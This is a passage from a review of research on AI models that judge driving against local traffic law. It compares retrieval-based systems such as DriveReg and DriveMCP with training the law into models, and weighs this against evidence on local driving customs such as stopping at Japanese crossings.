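The search in the third step depends on exact wording, so a search for "honk" will not find a handbook's paragraph on when to use the "horn". The final instruction can also still follow a foreign rule. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, an emergency vehicle comes up behind a Californian on a German motorway, and LLaDA's instruction is to move right and let it pass. That is the American rule, which the researchers describe as not standard in Germany. In slow or stationary motorway traffic, German drivers have to open a corridor between the leftmost lane and the lane next to it, so a driver in the left lane should move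 left. Li and colleagues present the example as a success. The error could come from the search or from GPT-4's own tendencies, and it is impossible to tell which from the instruction alone.

LLaDA's measured effect on driving was small. Li and colleagues tested a planner in Boston that had been trained on driving in Singapore. With LLaDA's guidance, its average distance from the human driver's path fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and its collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. Neither figure measures whether the driving was legal. They also asked 24 people to rate instructions for eight situations, and in about 70% of the ratings, the person judged that the instruction strictly followed local law. A separate check of 200 examples found no dangerous instructions, but it covered stop signs, red lights, heavy rain and pedestrians crossing the street. Most countries expect much the same of drivers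 in those situations, so the check could not have detected an instruction based on the wrong country's law.

*Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced word matching with a search by meaning. In its system, DriveReg, a VLM describes the camera images and writes a short query about the scene. A second model turns the query and every paragraph of the local regulations into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. DriveReg takes the closest paragraphs, discards any with a similarity below 0.28, and splits the rest into sentences. A second search picks the five best sentences for the prompt.

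On 20 difficult Boston scenarios, Cai and colleagues counted a search as successful only if it found every rule that applied. DriveReg's search succeeded in all 20, and their reconstruction of LLaDA's search succeeded in 11. That is a clear improvement, but a method that fails in one such scenario out of ten would still succeed in all 20 about 12% of the time.

Splitting a law into sentences for search is risky when an exception depends on a definition. A search might return the Texas exception for separate roadways without the sentence that rules out a left-turn lane as a divider. A judge reviewing the school-bus stop on East Oltorf Street in Austin might then excuse every vehicle that passed the bus.

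### From the passage to a verdict

DriveReg applies the retrieved sentences to a short list of actions, such as turning left at the current speed, while speeding up or while slowing down. GPT-4o, a later model than LLaDA's, sorts the rules into legal duties and safety advice and gives each action two verdicts. An action is compliant if it breaks no duty, and safe if it also follows the advice. DriveReg recommends only actions it judges safe, and it cites the rules behind each verdict. This is close to what a pretrained judge does, although a judge usually assesses past driving and DriveReg assesses actions a car might take next.

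DriveReg defines an illegal pass as unsafe even when it endangers nobody. Its "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts therefore cannot be used to separate lawbreaking from danger, which a supporter of a single physical standard would want to do.

*Driving with Regulation*, the first version of the study, published by Cai, Liu and colleagues in 2024, includes a Massachusetts case in which a car approaches a stopped school bus on a divided road. Without the regulations, GPT-4o judged that driving past would be illegal and unsafe. After the system retrieved a passage from the state's driving manual that lets drivers pass on a divided road, GPT-4o judged it legal and safe. The original answer would have been correct in New York. One case cannot show that GPT-4o was applying New York's rule, since it may just have been cautious, but here the retrieved text did correct a verdict that was too strict for Massachusetts.

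Supplied text can also make a verdict too strict. In another case from the 2024 study, a car on the through road reaches a T-junction without signs and continues at constant speed. On its own, GPT-4o rated this legal but unsafe. The system then found advice in the manual that drivers who have the right of way should still make sure the other driver is yielding. With that advice in the prompt, the verdict changed to illegal. Cai and colleagues counted the new verdict as correct, but it treated advice as a legal duty, even though DriveReg has a step for separating the two.

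For the 2026 version, Cai and colleagues wrote 360 text scenarios, 120 each for Boston, Singapore and Los Angeles, and labelled 140 real camera scenes from the same cities. The table shows how often the verdict on an action's legality matched their label.

| Test | GPT-4o without the regulations | DriveReg |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenarios, normal | 91% | 98% |
| Written scenarios, hard | 86% | 99% |
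| Camera scenes, Boston | 86% | 94% |
| Camera scenes, Los Angeles | 91% | 95% |
| Camera scenes, Singapore | 84% | 91% |

The hard written scenarios involved local rules or at least three rules at once, so a model's general knowledge should be weakest there. On these scenarios, the retrieved rules alone raised GPT-4o from 86% to 95%. DriveReg's more elaborate prompt, with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, accounts for the rest of the gain. The rules also improved four other language models' scores by 7 to 12 points.

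The camera results by city are harder to interpret. GPT-4o did best in Los Angeles and worst in Singapore, which would fit a bias toward American driving norms, but it did almost as badly in Boston. With 140 scenes split among three cities, gaps of a few points could also be due to chance. Some of DriveReg's remaining errors were unrelated to the law, such as mistaking a solid lane marking for a broken one.

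The researchers only had to replace Boston's documents with Singapore's to move DriveReg between the two cities. In their example, DriveReg correctly rated a right turn on red as illegal in Singapore. But cars drive on the left there, so that turn crosses oncoming traffic, and the accuracy figures are better evidence than this example that the switch works.

### Selecting the jurisdiction

Cai and colleagues chose the documents for each city themselves. A car that crosses a border needs a way to switch to the local documents. In *DriveMCP*, Nadiri, Cina and Rad (2026) built one into a system that advises drivers.

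In DriveMCP, a vision-language model checks the camera images for signs, speed limits and clues to the jurisdiction, such as the units on signs and the side of the road traffic uses. A parser turns the model's output into data fields, including a jurisdiction tag. Each field also records the system's confidence and the source and time of the information. When the tag changes, DriveMCP calls a rules server, which searches the new jurisdiction's rule pack. Each pack contains extracts from the traffic code, tables of signs and the local units, all under one version number.

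The server scores each passage d against a query q with a formula that mixes DriveReg's kind of search with LLaDA's:

S(q, d) = (1 − λ) × word match + λ × similarity of meaning

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. A low value suits queries that contain a sign code or a phrase from a statute, and a high value suits questions in ordinary language. If two passages conflict, statutes take priority over sign tables, and sign tables over other guidance. If the speed limit is still in doubt, the server uses the more conservative limit.

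Nadiri and colleagues tested DriveMCP in a driving simulator, with one rule pack for Britain and two for Germany. On routes that crossed into another jurisdiction, they counted traffic infractions such as speeding, illegal turns and failures to yield. The VLM alone had 0.9 infractions per 10 km. Adding retrieved passages to its prompt reduced the rate to 0.5, and the full system reduced it to 0.2. When the researchers removed retrieval from the full system, the rate went back up to 0.9. This suggests that DriveMCP's other parts, which include weather data and checks for unsafe gaps, did little to reduce infractions on these routes without the local rules.

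### Deciding when a provision applies

A search by meaning finds passages that resemble the scene, which may not be the ones that apply to it. Jian and colleagues give the example of a work zone, where a search may return general speed limits and miss the special duties for roadworks. They instead label laws and scenes with the same set of tags. A provision applies if the scene has every tag it requires.

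They divided four national traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions, each describing one scenario. They also built a taxonomy of 227 tags, such as "Road/Intersection/T-intersection", and marked by hand which tags belonged to each provision. Then they asked Qwen3-8B, a text-only language model, whether each provision described a scenario that included each tag.

The plain model found 95.6% of the correct tags (its recall), but only 19.3% of the tags it chose were correct (its precision). At those rates, a provision with ten correct tags would get nine or ten of them plus about 40 wrong ones.

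Jian and colleagues think the model relied on what usually appears together on real roads. Traffic lights are usually at intersections and pedestrian crossings. When a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model often added the tags for both, even if the provision specified neither. The model answered a separate yes-or-no question for each of 227 tags, so it had many chances to make this mistake.

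The list of tags could not fix the problem alone, because the plain model was already answering questions about the same list. The improvement came from giving each tag its own anchor, a string of 20 vectors that goes into the model together with the question. Training adjusts the anchors and leaves the model itself unchanged. For provision j and tag i, let y be 1 if the tag belongs and 0 if it does not, and let f be the probability that the model gives to "yes". The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

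- −log f, if y = 1
- −log(1 − f), if y = 0

A confident "yes" to a wrong tag produces a large loss, so training adjusts the anchor for "intersection" to steer the model towards "no" when a provision mentions only traffic lights. The researchers trained on four-fifths of the provisions and tested on the rest, repeating this until every provision had been tested.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
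| Plain model | 0.956 | 0.193 |
| Plain model, reasoning before it answers | 0.939 | 0.230 |
| Model with retrieved definitions of scenarios | 0.925 | 0.397 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.390 | 0.873 |
| One learned anchor shared by all tags | 0.944 | 0.161 |
| A written definition for each tag | 0.918 | 0.715 |
| A learned anchor for each tag | 0.953 | 0.763 |

With an anchor for each tag, the provision with ten correct tags would get about three wrong ones instead of 40. A shared anchor did no better than the plain model, so the improvement depends on separate information about each tag. Written definitions gave most of the benefit, and a lawyer could read and correct them, unlike learned vectors. Fine-tuning, which changed the model's own weights, made it miss most of the correct tags instead of adding wrong ones, because only a few tags belong to each provision and the model learned to answer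 "no" too often.

An extra tag on a law would cause the judge to miss offences. If a rule about red lights were wrongly tagged for pedestrian crossings, the system would not retrieve it at a red light with no crossing. A missing tag would cause the judge to fault lawful driving, because a work-zone speed limit without its work-zone tag would apply on every road.

Jian and colleagues then had the system write out what a driver must and must not do in 896 combinations of scene tags. They scored the results by how many words they shared with requirements written by hand. The system scored 0.733 on duties and 0.772 on prohibitions, while the best competing methods reached 0.364 and 0.390. The scenes were already tagged, so this tests whether a model can derive requirements from the law, not whether it can recognize what is in a picture. The plain model scored only 0.234 and 0.152, even though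 it had done well on questions in the style of a driving-licence exam, so a judge could pass a written test on local law and still fail to apply that law to a scene.

### Training the law into the model

Searches take time and sometimes fail. A judge already trained on the local rules would need neither a search nor a long prompt. Ma and colleagues tried to build such knowledge into VLMs that answer multiple-choice questions about driving, using a method called DriveOPD. It is a form of distillation, in which a student model is trained to imitate a teacher model. In DriveOPD, the two start as copies of the same model.

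The teacher sees the picture, the question and the traffic handbook for the country, with every country name replaced by "this country". The student sees only the picture and the question. The student writes an answer, and at each step both models give a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed. The loss is:

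L = (1/|y|) Σₜ KL( T(· | x, q, r, y₍<t₎) ‖ S(· | x, q, y₍<t₎) )

- x is the picture, q the question and r the rule text, which only the teacher has.
- y is the student's answer, |y| its length in tokens, and y₍<t₎ the part of it before position t.
- T and S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ T(v) log(T(v)/S(v)) over all tokens v. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal, and large when the student gives little probability to a token that the teacher favours.

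The loss is the average gap between what the model would write with the rules and what it would write without them. Suppose the next token is either "stop" or "go". The teacher, which sees the rule, gives "stop" 0.9 and "go" 0.1, while the student, which doesn't, gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. If training brings the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

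After training, the models answered without any rule text. Accuracy on GeoDrive-Bench, Ma and colleagues' six-country benchmark, rose from 57.9% to 75.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 61.0% to 77.3% for InternVL3-8B. Accuracy also became more even across the six countries, with the standard deviation falling from about 12 points to 4.5 for Qwen and from about 11 to 4.9 for InternVL.

Ma and colleagues trained on all 5,053 questions in the benchmark and then tested on the same questions, so these gains don't show how the student model would do on new questions, pictures or countries. They point out that the correct answers never entered the loss, so this is not label leakage in the usual sense. But the benchmark's answers came from the country handbooks, and the teacher model had access to those handbooks while training the student on every test question. The student may have learned to recognize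 Japanese signs and apply Japanese rules, or it may have memorized which answer went with which picture. Memorization is less likely because training made only a single pass through the data, but ruling it out would require testing on questions kept out of training.

A model trained on the benchmark would also learn its mixture of law and habit. For a pedestrian crossing in India, for example, the expected action is to yield by law but in practice to "slow and assert with mixed traffic". Nobody could later remove the habit from a model trained on entries like that and keep the law.

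In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a driving model with reinforcement learning. A VLM extracts facts about the scene, the system works out what each possible action would lead to, and the reward favours actions that obey traffic rules encoded in logic. On held-out simulator data, the trained model matched expert actions more often and complied better with the encoded rules than a model trained only by imitation. The driving model learns the law through training, but the judging component still applies explicit rules that an engineer can inspect.

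Supplying a model with local rules can also be combined with training. In *Vision-Language Truck Driving Advisories Grounded in Provincial Rules and Forecast Risks* (2026), a larger vision-language model receives the retrieved rules of a province and writes advice for truck drivers, citing the passages that apply. A consistency check removes faulty examples, and a smaller model learns from the rest. The evaluation used held-out driving data from the study's four provinces, so it tested the smaller model on new scenes but not in a new province.

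### Auditing, amending and adding laws

If a developer disputes a low score for passing a school bus, and the judge worked from supplied text, an auditor can look up the passage and check whether it was the right one. DriveMCP logs the passages it retrieved, the version of the rule pack and the outputs that led to its advice. A citation does not prove that the model followed the passage, as LLaDA's advice for the German motorway suggests, but it shows the auditor where to start looking. If the law was trained into the judge instead, the auditor can only ask it for a reason, which comes from the same weights as the verdict and could contain the same mistake.

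Laws also change. If New York adopted the proposed school-bus exemption for oncoming drivers on some divided roads, the operator of a judge with supplied rules would replace one section of text on the day the change took effect. The operator would also need to keep the old text, because drives recorded before that day should still be judged under the old law. DriveMCP's version numbers and effective dates would make that possible. Nadiri and colleagues warn that rule packs can go out of date and searches can go wrong, and their system lowers its confidence when a newer pack is known to exist.

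After an amendment, an operator who had trained the law into a model would have to retrain it. Retraining takes little computing, since DriveOPD took six to eight hours on four processors for each model. It would be harder to check that the model had dropped the old rule and kept the others. Putting the amendment in the prompt might not be enough. Ma and colleagues count it as an advantage that an irrelevant rule in the prompt usually does less harm to their trained models, but a model that gives less weight to the prompt might also give too little weight to a new law, which they did not test.

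In principle, DriveReg needs only a new country's documents to work there, and its results in three cities support that. Jian and colleagues' method needs more preparation. They trained their anchors on hand-labelled Chinese provisions. They also attached legal requirements to road maps in American cities, but they measured accuracy only on Chinese law. DriveOPD has no results for countries outside the six it covers. To add Australia, for example, its developers would have to write a handbook, collect scenes and train again, or hope that the rules from Japan and Britain help there.

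Speed is the main argument for training a judge on the law instead of supplying the text. DriveReg took about two seconds to give a verdict with reasons and one second without, and a car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in two seconds. That delay matters when a judge monitors live traffic. But supplying the law can be fast: DriveMCP gave its advice in about 0.3 seconds in simulation by calling its tools in parallel and storing frequent answers. For grading recorded drives, where a second's delay hardly matters and disputes over scores are likely, supplying the text is the better choice on present evidence.

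### When the location is wrong

A judge that selects its law by jurisdiction will apply the wrong law throughout if it misidentifies the jurisdiction. DriveMCP infers the place from camera images. Its test used Britain and Germany, which are easy to tell apart because they use different units and drive on different sides of the road. Those clues would not distinguish Germany from France, or Texas from New York. Nadiri and colleagues tested the system with missed signs, misread speed limits and undetected road users, but not with a wrong jurisdiction tag.

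Reviewers can see this kind of mistake. If the British rule pack is cited for a drive in Munich, a reviewer can correct the tag and run the judge again. The mistake should also be rare, since a satellite position and a map show which law applies in most places. Jian and colleagues' maps also attach the legal requirements to the road itself, so locating the car identifies the rules that apply to it.

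DriveOPD's models have to infer the country from the picture while they answer the question, and they do not report it separately. If a model mistakes a street in Singapore for one in Britain, the only sign may be a wrong answer, and the answer will often be right anyway because the two countries share so many rules. Giving the model the country's name might not help much, because the teacher's handbook always read "this country" and the student's prompt contained no name, so nothing in the training connected the word "Japan" with Japanese rules. A judge built this way might therefore make poor use of its location, which its operator almost always knows.

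## The case for local practice, and for a common minimum

Knowing the local law is not enough to predict what other drivers will do. Supporters of judging by local practice therefore want a safety judge to consider how people in a place actually drive. If a car follows the law while the drivers around it follow a custom, they cannot predict what it will do, and it may cause a crash that following the custom would have avoided. Opponents reply that some customs are dangerous, and that a judge that had learned them would approve of driving that kills people.

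Pedestrian crossings in Japan provide evidence for both sides. The law requires drivers to stop at a crossing without signals for anyone crossing or about to cross, but for years very few did.

### Stopping when nobody expects it

In June 2017 the Japan Automobile Federation (JAF) asked 4,965 car users why drivers do not stop at crossings without traffic signals, or cannot stop even when they want to. Each could pick up to three reasons. The table shows some of their answers, from JAF's *「信号機のない横断歩道」に関するアンケート調査結果* (2017).

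| Reason | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Oncoming cars will not stop, which makes stopping dangerous | 44.9% |
| Nobody is behind, so the pedestrian can cross once this car has passed | 41.1% |
| It is unclear whether the pedestrian wants to cross | 38.4% |
| The car behind might run into the stopped car, or has done so before | 33.5% |
| Pedestrians sometimes let the car go first | 19.9% |
| Drivers do not know that the pedestrian has priority | 4.2% |

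The most common answer describes a real danger, which is that a pedestrian who sees one car stop may walk out in front of another that doesn't. One respondent, a woman in her fifties from Tokyo, had stopped at a crossing when the car behind overtook her, and she worried that a driver like that could hit the person she was letting cross.

These are opinions about danger, not counts of crashes. JAF recruited only through its own website, 86% of the respondents were men, and people explaining why drivers break a law may prefer reasons that excuse those drivers. The fear also seems to persist after the custom behind it has changed. JAF's Kumamoto branch (JAF熊本支部, 2026) still often hears from drivers who fear being hit from behind, although 77.4% of drivers in the prefecture stopped in 2025, which gives the driver behind good reason to expect a stop.

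JAF also asked how best to prevent such collisions, and 90.8% chose slowing down early. A car travelling at 50 km/h that starts braking 50 metres before the crossing can stop in time by slowing at about 2 metres per second squared, while one that starts braking at 15 metres must slow at more than 6. Both cars obey the law, but the second is much more likely to surprise the driver behind. A judge could therefore use local practice to assess how a car stopped, without accepting local practice as a reason not to stop.

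### Forecasting what other people will do

A judge may need information about a local custom even if it doesn't treat that custom as a standard. For example, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety lets a car with a green light assume that a pedestrian waiting at a red signal will stay on the pavement, which is a safer assumption in some cities than in others.

For *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours* (2017), Pelé, Bellut and colleagues filmed pedestrians at three signalled crossings in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya. They filmed each site for an hour a day over six days and randomly sampled two ten-minute periods from each day. Pedestrians crossed against the red light in 41.9% of 3,814 crossings in Strasbourg and 2.1% of 1,631 in Nagoya. Pedestrians in Nagoya were also half as likely to be influenced by other people when crossing on red, so one person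 stepping out is a stronger sign in Strasbourg that more will follow.

Seven crossings in two cities cannot represent France and Japan. The researchers chose sites with similar traffic speeds and numbers of pedestrians, but gaps in the traffic may have been more frequent at some sites than at others. The 41.9% figure may overstate the chance that someone waiting at the kerb will walk in front of a car, because people may cross on red mainly when the road is clear. Still, a car that passes a group of waiting pedestrians at full speed probably takes a bigger risk in Strasbourg than in the Japanese city. A judge could demand more caution in Strasbourg while holding both cities to the same standard of safety. It would be using local practice to predict what pedestrians will do, which even a supporter of a single physical standard can accept.

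Drivers in different countries may also disagree about when a situation calls for a reaction. In *A comparison of hazard perception and hazard prediction tests*, Ventsislavova, Crundall and colleagues (2019) showed clips from China, Spain and the United Kingdom to more than 300 drivers from those countries. One test timed how quickly drivers responded to a hazard. In the other, the clip stopped just as the hazard began, and drivers had to predict what would happen next.

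British drivers reported more hazards than Chinese drivers in the timed test, but drivers from all three countries were equally good at predicting what came next. Experienced drivers did better than inexperienced ones only on prediction. Ventsislavova and colleagues conclude that culture affects how much danger drivers need to see before they respond, but not how well they predict it.

Other evidence is less clear. *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers* cites an earlier comparison in which Malaysian drivers predicted hazards less accurately than British ones. In *Evaluating Hazard Perception and Prediction Across Different Countries*, Ventsislavova suggests that traditional timed tests may work less well in regions with more crashes, partly because people there have a different threshold for reporting a hazard.

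All these studies tested people, but the distinction between forecasting and setting a threshold applies to a pretrained judge too. Answering "Is this dangerous?" requires both a forecast and a threshold for acceptable risk, and that threshold may be a home-country default. Answering "Will the cyclist move into the car's path?" mainly requires a forecast. A developer who asks the judge both questions can see whether it missed the cyclist or detected her and considered the gap acceptable.

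### Ten years of change at Japanese crossings

Customs can change faster than laws. Every year since 2016, JAF has measured how many drivers stop at unsignalled crossings. *なぜ長野県は「信号機のない横断歩道」の一時停止率が全国で最も高いのか？*, an article in Honda's road-safety magazine Safety Japan, describes the method. JAF returns each year to the same two sites in each of Japan's 47 prefectures and keeps their locations secret. At each site, a staff member tries to cross 50 times, standing in a set position and stepping forward at a set moment.

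The table shows the results beside the number of drivers police caught obstructing pedestrians. The figures up to 2025 come from a report on a trial of warning lights, *千葉県船橋市におけるRRFBの実証実験の報告* (吉村 [Yoshimura], 2026), and the latest from a regional newspaper story, *信号機ない横断歩道の一時停止率、大分県39.4％で最下位 JAF調査、全国平均61.1％* (大分合同新聞, 2026).

| Year | Drivers who stopped | Police cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7.6% | 111,142 |
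| 2018 | 8.6% | 181,290 |
| 2020 | 21.3% | 290,532 |
| 2022 | 39.8% | 336,504 |
| 2024 | 53.0% | 323,268 |
| 2025 | 56.7% | 301,152 |
| 2026 | 61.1% | – |

The duty to stop applied throughout, so a change in the basic rule cannot explain the rise. Police enforcement probably explains some of it, but the stopping rate did not rise and fall with the number of cases. Cases rose by 63% between 2016 and 2018, while the stopping rate went up by one percentage point. After 2022, cases fell by about a tenth and the rate rose by another 17 points. Drivers may have responded late to the earlier enforcement, and police will catch fewer drivers once more of them stop. Publicity campaigns were running at the same time, and these figures do not show how much each cause contributed.

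Local habits also differed widely under the same national law. In 2019, 68.6% of drivers stopped in Nagano prefecture, against 17.1% nationally. In Tochigi, the rate rose from 0.9% in 2018 to 74.8% in 2023 and had fallen to 67.8% by 2025, according to TEAM STOP TOCHIGI's *ずっと止まれる栃木県 啓発キャンペーン* (2026), a leaflet from the prefecture's own campaign. 新潟県立生涯学習推進センター (2024), an adult education centre in Niigata, reports a rise there from 23.2% to 49.0% in a single year. Each prefecture's rate comes from only two sites, so some of these swings may reflect a change on one street. The national average is much more reliable because it covers 94 sites.

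Drivers' habits of giving way can differ even between neighbouring crossings. In the trial that Yoshimura reports, researchers equipped a crossing in Funabashi, near Tokyo, with yellow lights that flashed when a pedestrian pressed a button. They filmed this crossing and one without lights about 100 metres away for 24 hours before installation and on five later occasions. After a year, 61.4% of drivers gave way at the first crossing even when the lights were off, up from 43.4%. At the other crossing, the share rose from 44.8% to 51.8%. Bus drivers, who passed the lights many times a day, gave way more often than drivers of ordinary cars.

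The Funabashi researchers followed North American studies in counting a driver who slowed down for a pedestrian as giving way, but Japanese law requires the driver to stop. They describe the rules in California and Vancouver as allowing either, provided the pedestrian goes first. An AI judge using this definition could approve of a car in Funabashi that broke the law by slowing down without stopping.

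A judge that learned Japanese practice from 2018 footage would treat driving past a waiting pedestrian as normal. By 2026, drivers who did this would be in the minority nationally, though still in the majority in Oita, where only 39.4% stopped. Respecting local practice therefore requires recent data for a fairly small area, whereas a statute stays valid across its jurisdiction until someone amends it.

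Written descriptions of a custom may also be unreliable. In *令和７年度ネットリサーチ「歩行者に対する保護意識及び横断歩道における安全な交通行動」に関する調査結果報告書* (2025), a survey of 1,000 people by the Ibaraki prefectural government, 77.0% said they always or usually stopped. Another 12.2% did not drive, so the share among drivers was almost 88%. JAF's observers saw 56.7% of drivers stop nationally in the same year. Ibaraki may be better than average, but people also tend to describe themselves as better drivers than they are. A model that learned about Japanese driving mostly from text might therefore overestimate how closely the custom follows the law.

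### Does a common habit count as an accepted one?

A moral relativist can defend local practice even when it looks dangerous to outsiders. Gilbert Harman's *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) argued that judgements of right and wrong make sense only in relation to an agreement within some group. The agreement can be tacit, and people reach it through a kind of bargaining in which some have more power than others. On this view, if drivers and pedestrians in a town have agreed that cars go first, a judge built on another country's norms has no standing to fault them.

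A habit can be common without anyone having agreed to it. JAF surveyed car users, but it also asked them to answer as pedestrians. Asked about unpleasant or dangerous experiences at crossings, 67.9% said they had had to wait for the traffic to clear because no car would stop, and 19.0% said a car had hit or nearly hit them. The custom of driving on had survived among people who disliked it when they were on foot. Harman's account can explain this, because a driver has the stronger bargaining position, but that does not make the result fairer to the pedestrian.

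Road deaths give another reason for doubt. In its *Global status report on road safety 2023*, the World Health Organization estimated that 1.19 million people died on the roads in 2021, about 15 per 100,000. The risk of dying was roughly three times as high in low-income countries as in high-income ones. A judge that took its risk norm from ordinary local driving could tolerate the most danger where people already face the most. The death rates are a reason to want a minimum standard, but they don't show where to set it or which customs are to blame, because they also depend on the roads, the vehicles and how soon an ambulance arrives.

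Another way to find out what people accept is to ask them. In the best-known attempt, *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions through an online game in which players chose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. Most people everywhere preferred to save more lives and to save humans over animals. The preference for saving the young over the old was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, and players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

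The players were internet volunteers who chose between outcomes known with certainty, in emergencies that few drivers ever face. We cannot tell from their choices how much room people leave cyclists in everyday driving. A majority preference also does not make a choice right. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already rejected any selection of victims by age or sex in 2017. The experiment is evidence that moral attitudes vary between countries, but it contains almost nothing that a driving judge could apply.

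### Conventions and rules that protect

Custom has more authority over some rules than over others. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), gave an account that fits the side of the road almost perfectly. Put roughly, a regular way of behaving is a convention in a group when:

- nearly everyone in the group behaves that way, and expects the others to;
- nearly everyone prefers to do so as long as the others do;
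- some other way of behaving would have served if everyone had followed that instead;
- all of this is common knowledge in the group.

If a share p of oncoming drivers keep left, a driver who keeps left conflicts with 1 − p of them, and a driver who keeps right conflicts with p. Keeping left is therefore safer whenever p is more than one half, and the safer side depends only on what other drivers do. The British habit of flashing headlights to let someone go first also depends on other drivers understanding it the same way. A judge that ignored such a custom would misread what both drivers were doing.

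Passing distance for cyclists is a different sort of rule. If every driver in a town left only 30 centimetres, the practice could be stable, everyone could expect it, and drivers might like it because it saved time. Cyclists would still be in just as much danger, so their claim to more room does not depend on how many drivers already give it.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Adults who drive, walk and ride buses both impose and bear the ordinary risks of traffic, and they benefit in return. An eight-year-old who never drives benefits much less from a custom that lets cars hurry past.

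Most traffic rules are part convention and part protection. Stopping at a crossing protects the pedestrian, but it protects her better when oncoming drivers stop too, which is why so many of JAF's respondents thought it dangerous to be the only driver who stops. A supporter of custom can fairly say that a protective rule sometimes needs a convention before it works well. But that supports spreading the convention, and stopping carefully in the meantime, much more than it supports a judge that rewards cars for driving on with the majority.

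The school-bus rule exists largely to protect children who forget how drivers behave or are too young to have learned. Albany and Munich require different things of drivers, and children in each place can learn what to expect. If every driver in Albany passed stopped buses at 50 km/h, children there could learn to wait, as they do at other roads. But a convention protects only people who know it and keep to it, so a child who forgot or hadn't learned would still be in danger. The child's claim to protection is therefore no weaker when many drivers ignore the rule, as they did with the stopped bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin.

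The details of the rule for protecting children near a stopped bus are still partly a matter of convention. New York requires traffic to stop, while Germany lets it pass very slowly. In principle, hazard lights can work as well as red lights and a folding stop arm, as long as drivers recognise the signal.

### Where to put the minimum

One could combine these points by letting local custom settle matters of coordination, as long as no custom reduces the protection of other people below a common minimum. The minimum would matter most for children, pedestrians and cyclists, who cannot protect themselves from a car.

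Distinguishing conventions from protective rules does not determine how strict a common minimum should be. Germany and many American states both set a minimum distance for passing cyclists, but Germany's is larger. If the judge used the larger distance everywhere, it would be applying Germany's risk norm abroad and calling it a common minimum. The smaller distance would add nothing in countries that already require more.

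A minimum that depends on what the car can do avoids some of this. The judge could ask whether the car was able to stop for something a person nearby might foreseeably do. The answer would vary by place, because stepping out on red is more foreseeable in Strasbourg than in Nagoya, but the level of protection would stay the same. Somebody would still have to decide how unlikely an action must be before a driver may disregard it. That threshold is a risk norm, and neither Lewis's account nor Hansson's test sets it.

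The judge can also affect local driving norms. If developers use its verdicts as a training reward, and those verdicts favour whatever most drivers do, a large fleet will copy the local custom and make it more common. In Oita, such a judge could have trained cars to drive past pedestrians just as drivers in the rest of Japan were learning to stop. A judge that applied a minimum standard would make such customs less common, though it would cause some friction with drivers who expected the old behaviour.

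### Asking a strict judge to respect custom

A legal experiment gives some reason to doubt that an operator could write "take local custom into account" in the prompt and rely on the model to find the right balance. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave language models a case that Klerman and Spamann had earlier put to 61 US federal judges. The task used only text and concerned a lawsuit rather than driving.

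In the case, a woman suffers severe injuries as a passenger in a friend's car, and her losses other than medical bills and lost income come to $750,000. The accident happened in Kansas while both friends lived in Nebraska, or the other way round. The Kansas law in the file capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap. The court sat in one of two other states, which choose the applicable law differently:

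- Wyoming has a firm rule. The court applies the law of the state where the accident happened.
- South Dakota has a looser standard. The court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers took to be the state where both friends lived.

The materials also made either the injured woman or the driver more sympathetic, which produced eight versions. In 2025, Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 on each version 25 times, with all the briefs and legal sources in the prompt. The table shows how often each decision-maker chose the law that the designers considered correct.

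| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Sympathy for one side did not significantly affect the human judges or any model. The cap seems to have mattered to the judges. Only 31% applied it, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases, and they avoided it more under South Dakota's loose standard than under Wyoming's rule. GPT-5 gave the designers' answer every time. Posner and Saran suggest some judges thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her losses. They also doubt every departure from that answer was an error, because South Dakota's standard lists several factors and arguably allows more than one answer.

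This is more encouraging for a judge that has to apply the text of a traffic law than for one that has to respect custom. Phrases such as "moderate speed" let drivers and courts fit the law to the circumstances, and a model that always settled on one strict reading would prevent that. In an earlier study with a different case, Posner and Saran tried to prompt a GPT model into deciding as experienced judges do, and failed. One reason they offer is that models learn from textbooks and published opinions, which describe judges as following the law more faithfully than they do. Driving manuals and drivers' accounts of themselves could similarly lead a model to overestimate how closely drivers follow the law.

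The evidence is indirect, because no model in the experiment had to weigh a custom against a statute, and a judge's dislike of a damages cap is not a local driving habit. Models that follow supplied text closely might also follow a supplied custom. An operator could state in the prompt that drivers in Britain flash their headlights to give way, and the judge might apply that as reliably as a statute. The operator would have to decide which customs to include, and could leave out the dangerous ones.

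GPT-4.1 followed the law in every South Dakota case and in none of the Wyoming cases. Its average score of 50% looks like guessing and hides how consistent it was within each state. Posner and Saran think it may have preferred the law of the friends' home state regardless of the court's own rule, even though the prompt included that rule.

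## Which country language models assume when none is named

The best evidence on whether pretrained models default to a home country comes from text models that answered questions about law and everyday facts. These models were not shown roads or asked to score driving, but their answers are still relevant to driving judges because a VLM usually contains a language model and probably gets much of its legal knowledge from text.

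### Forty-four questions with the country left out

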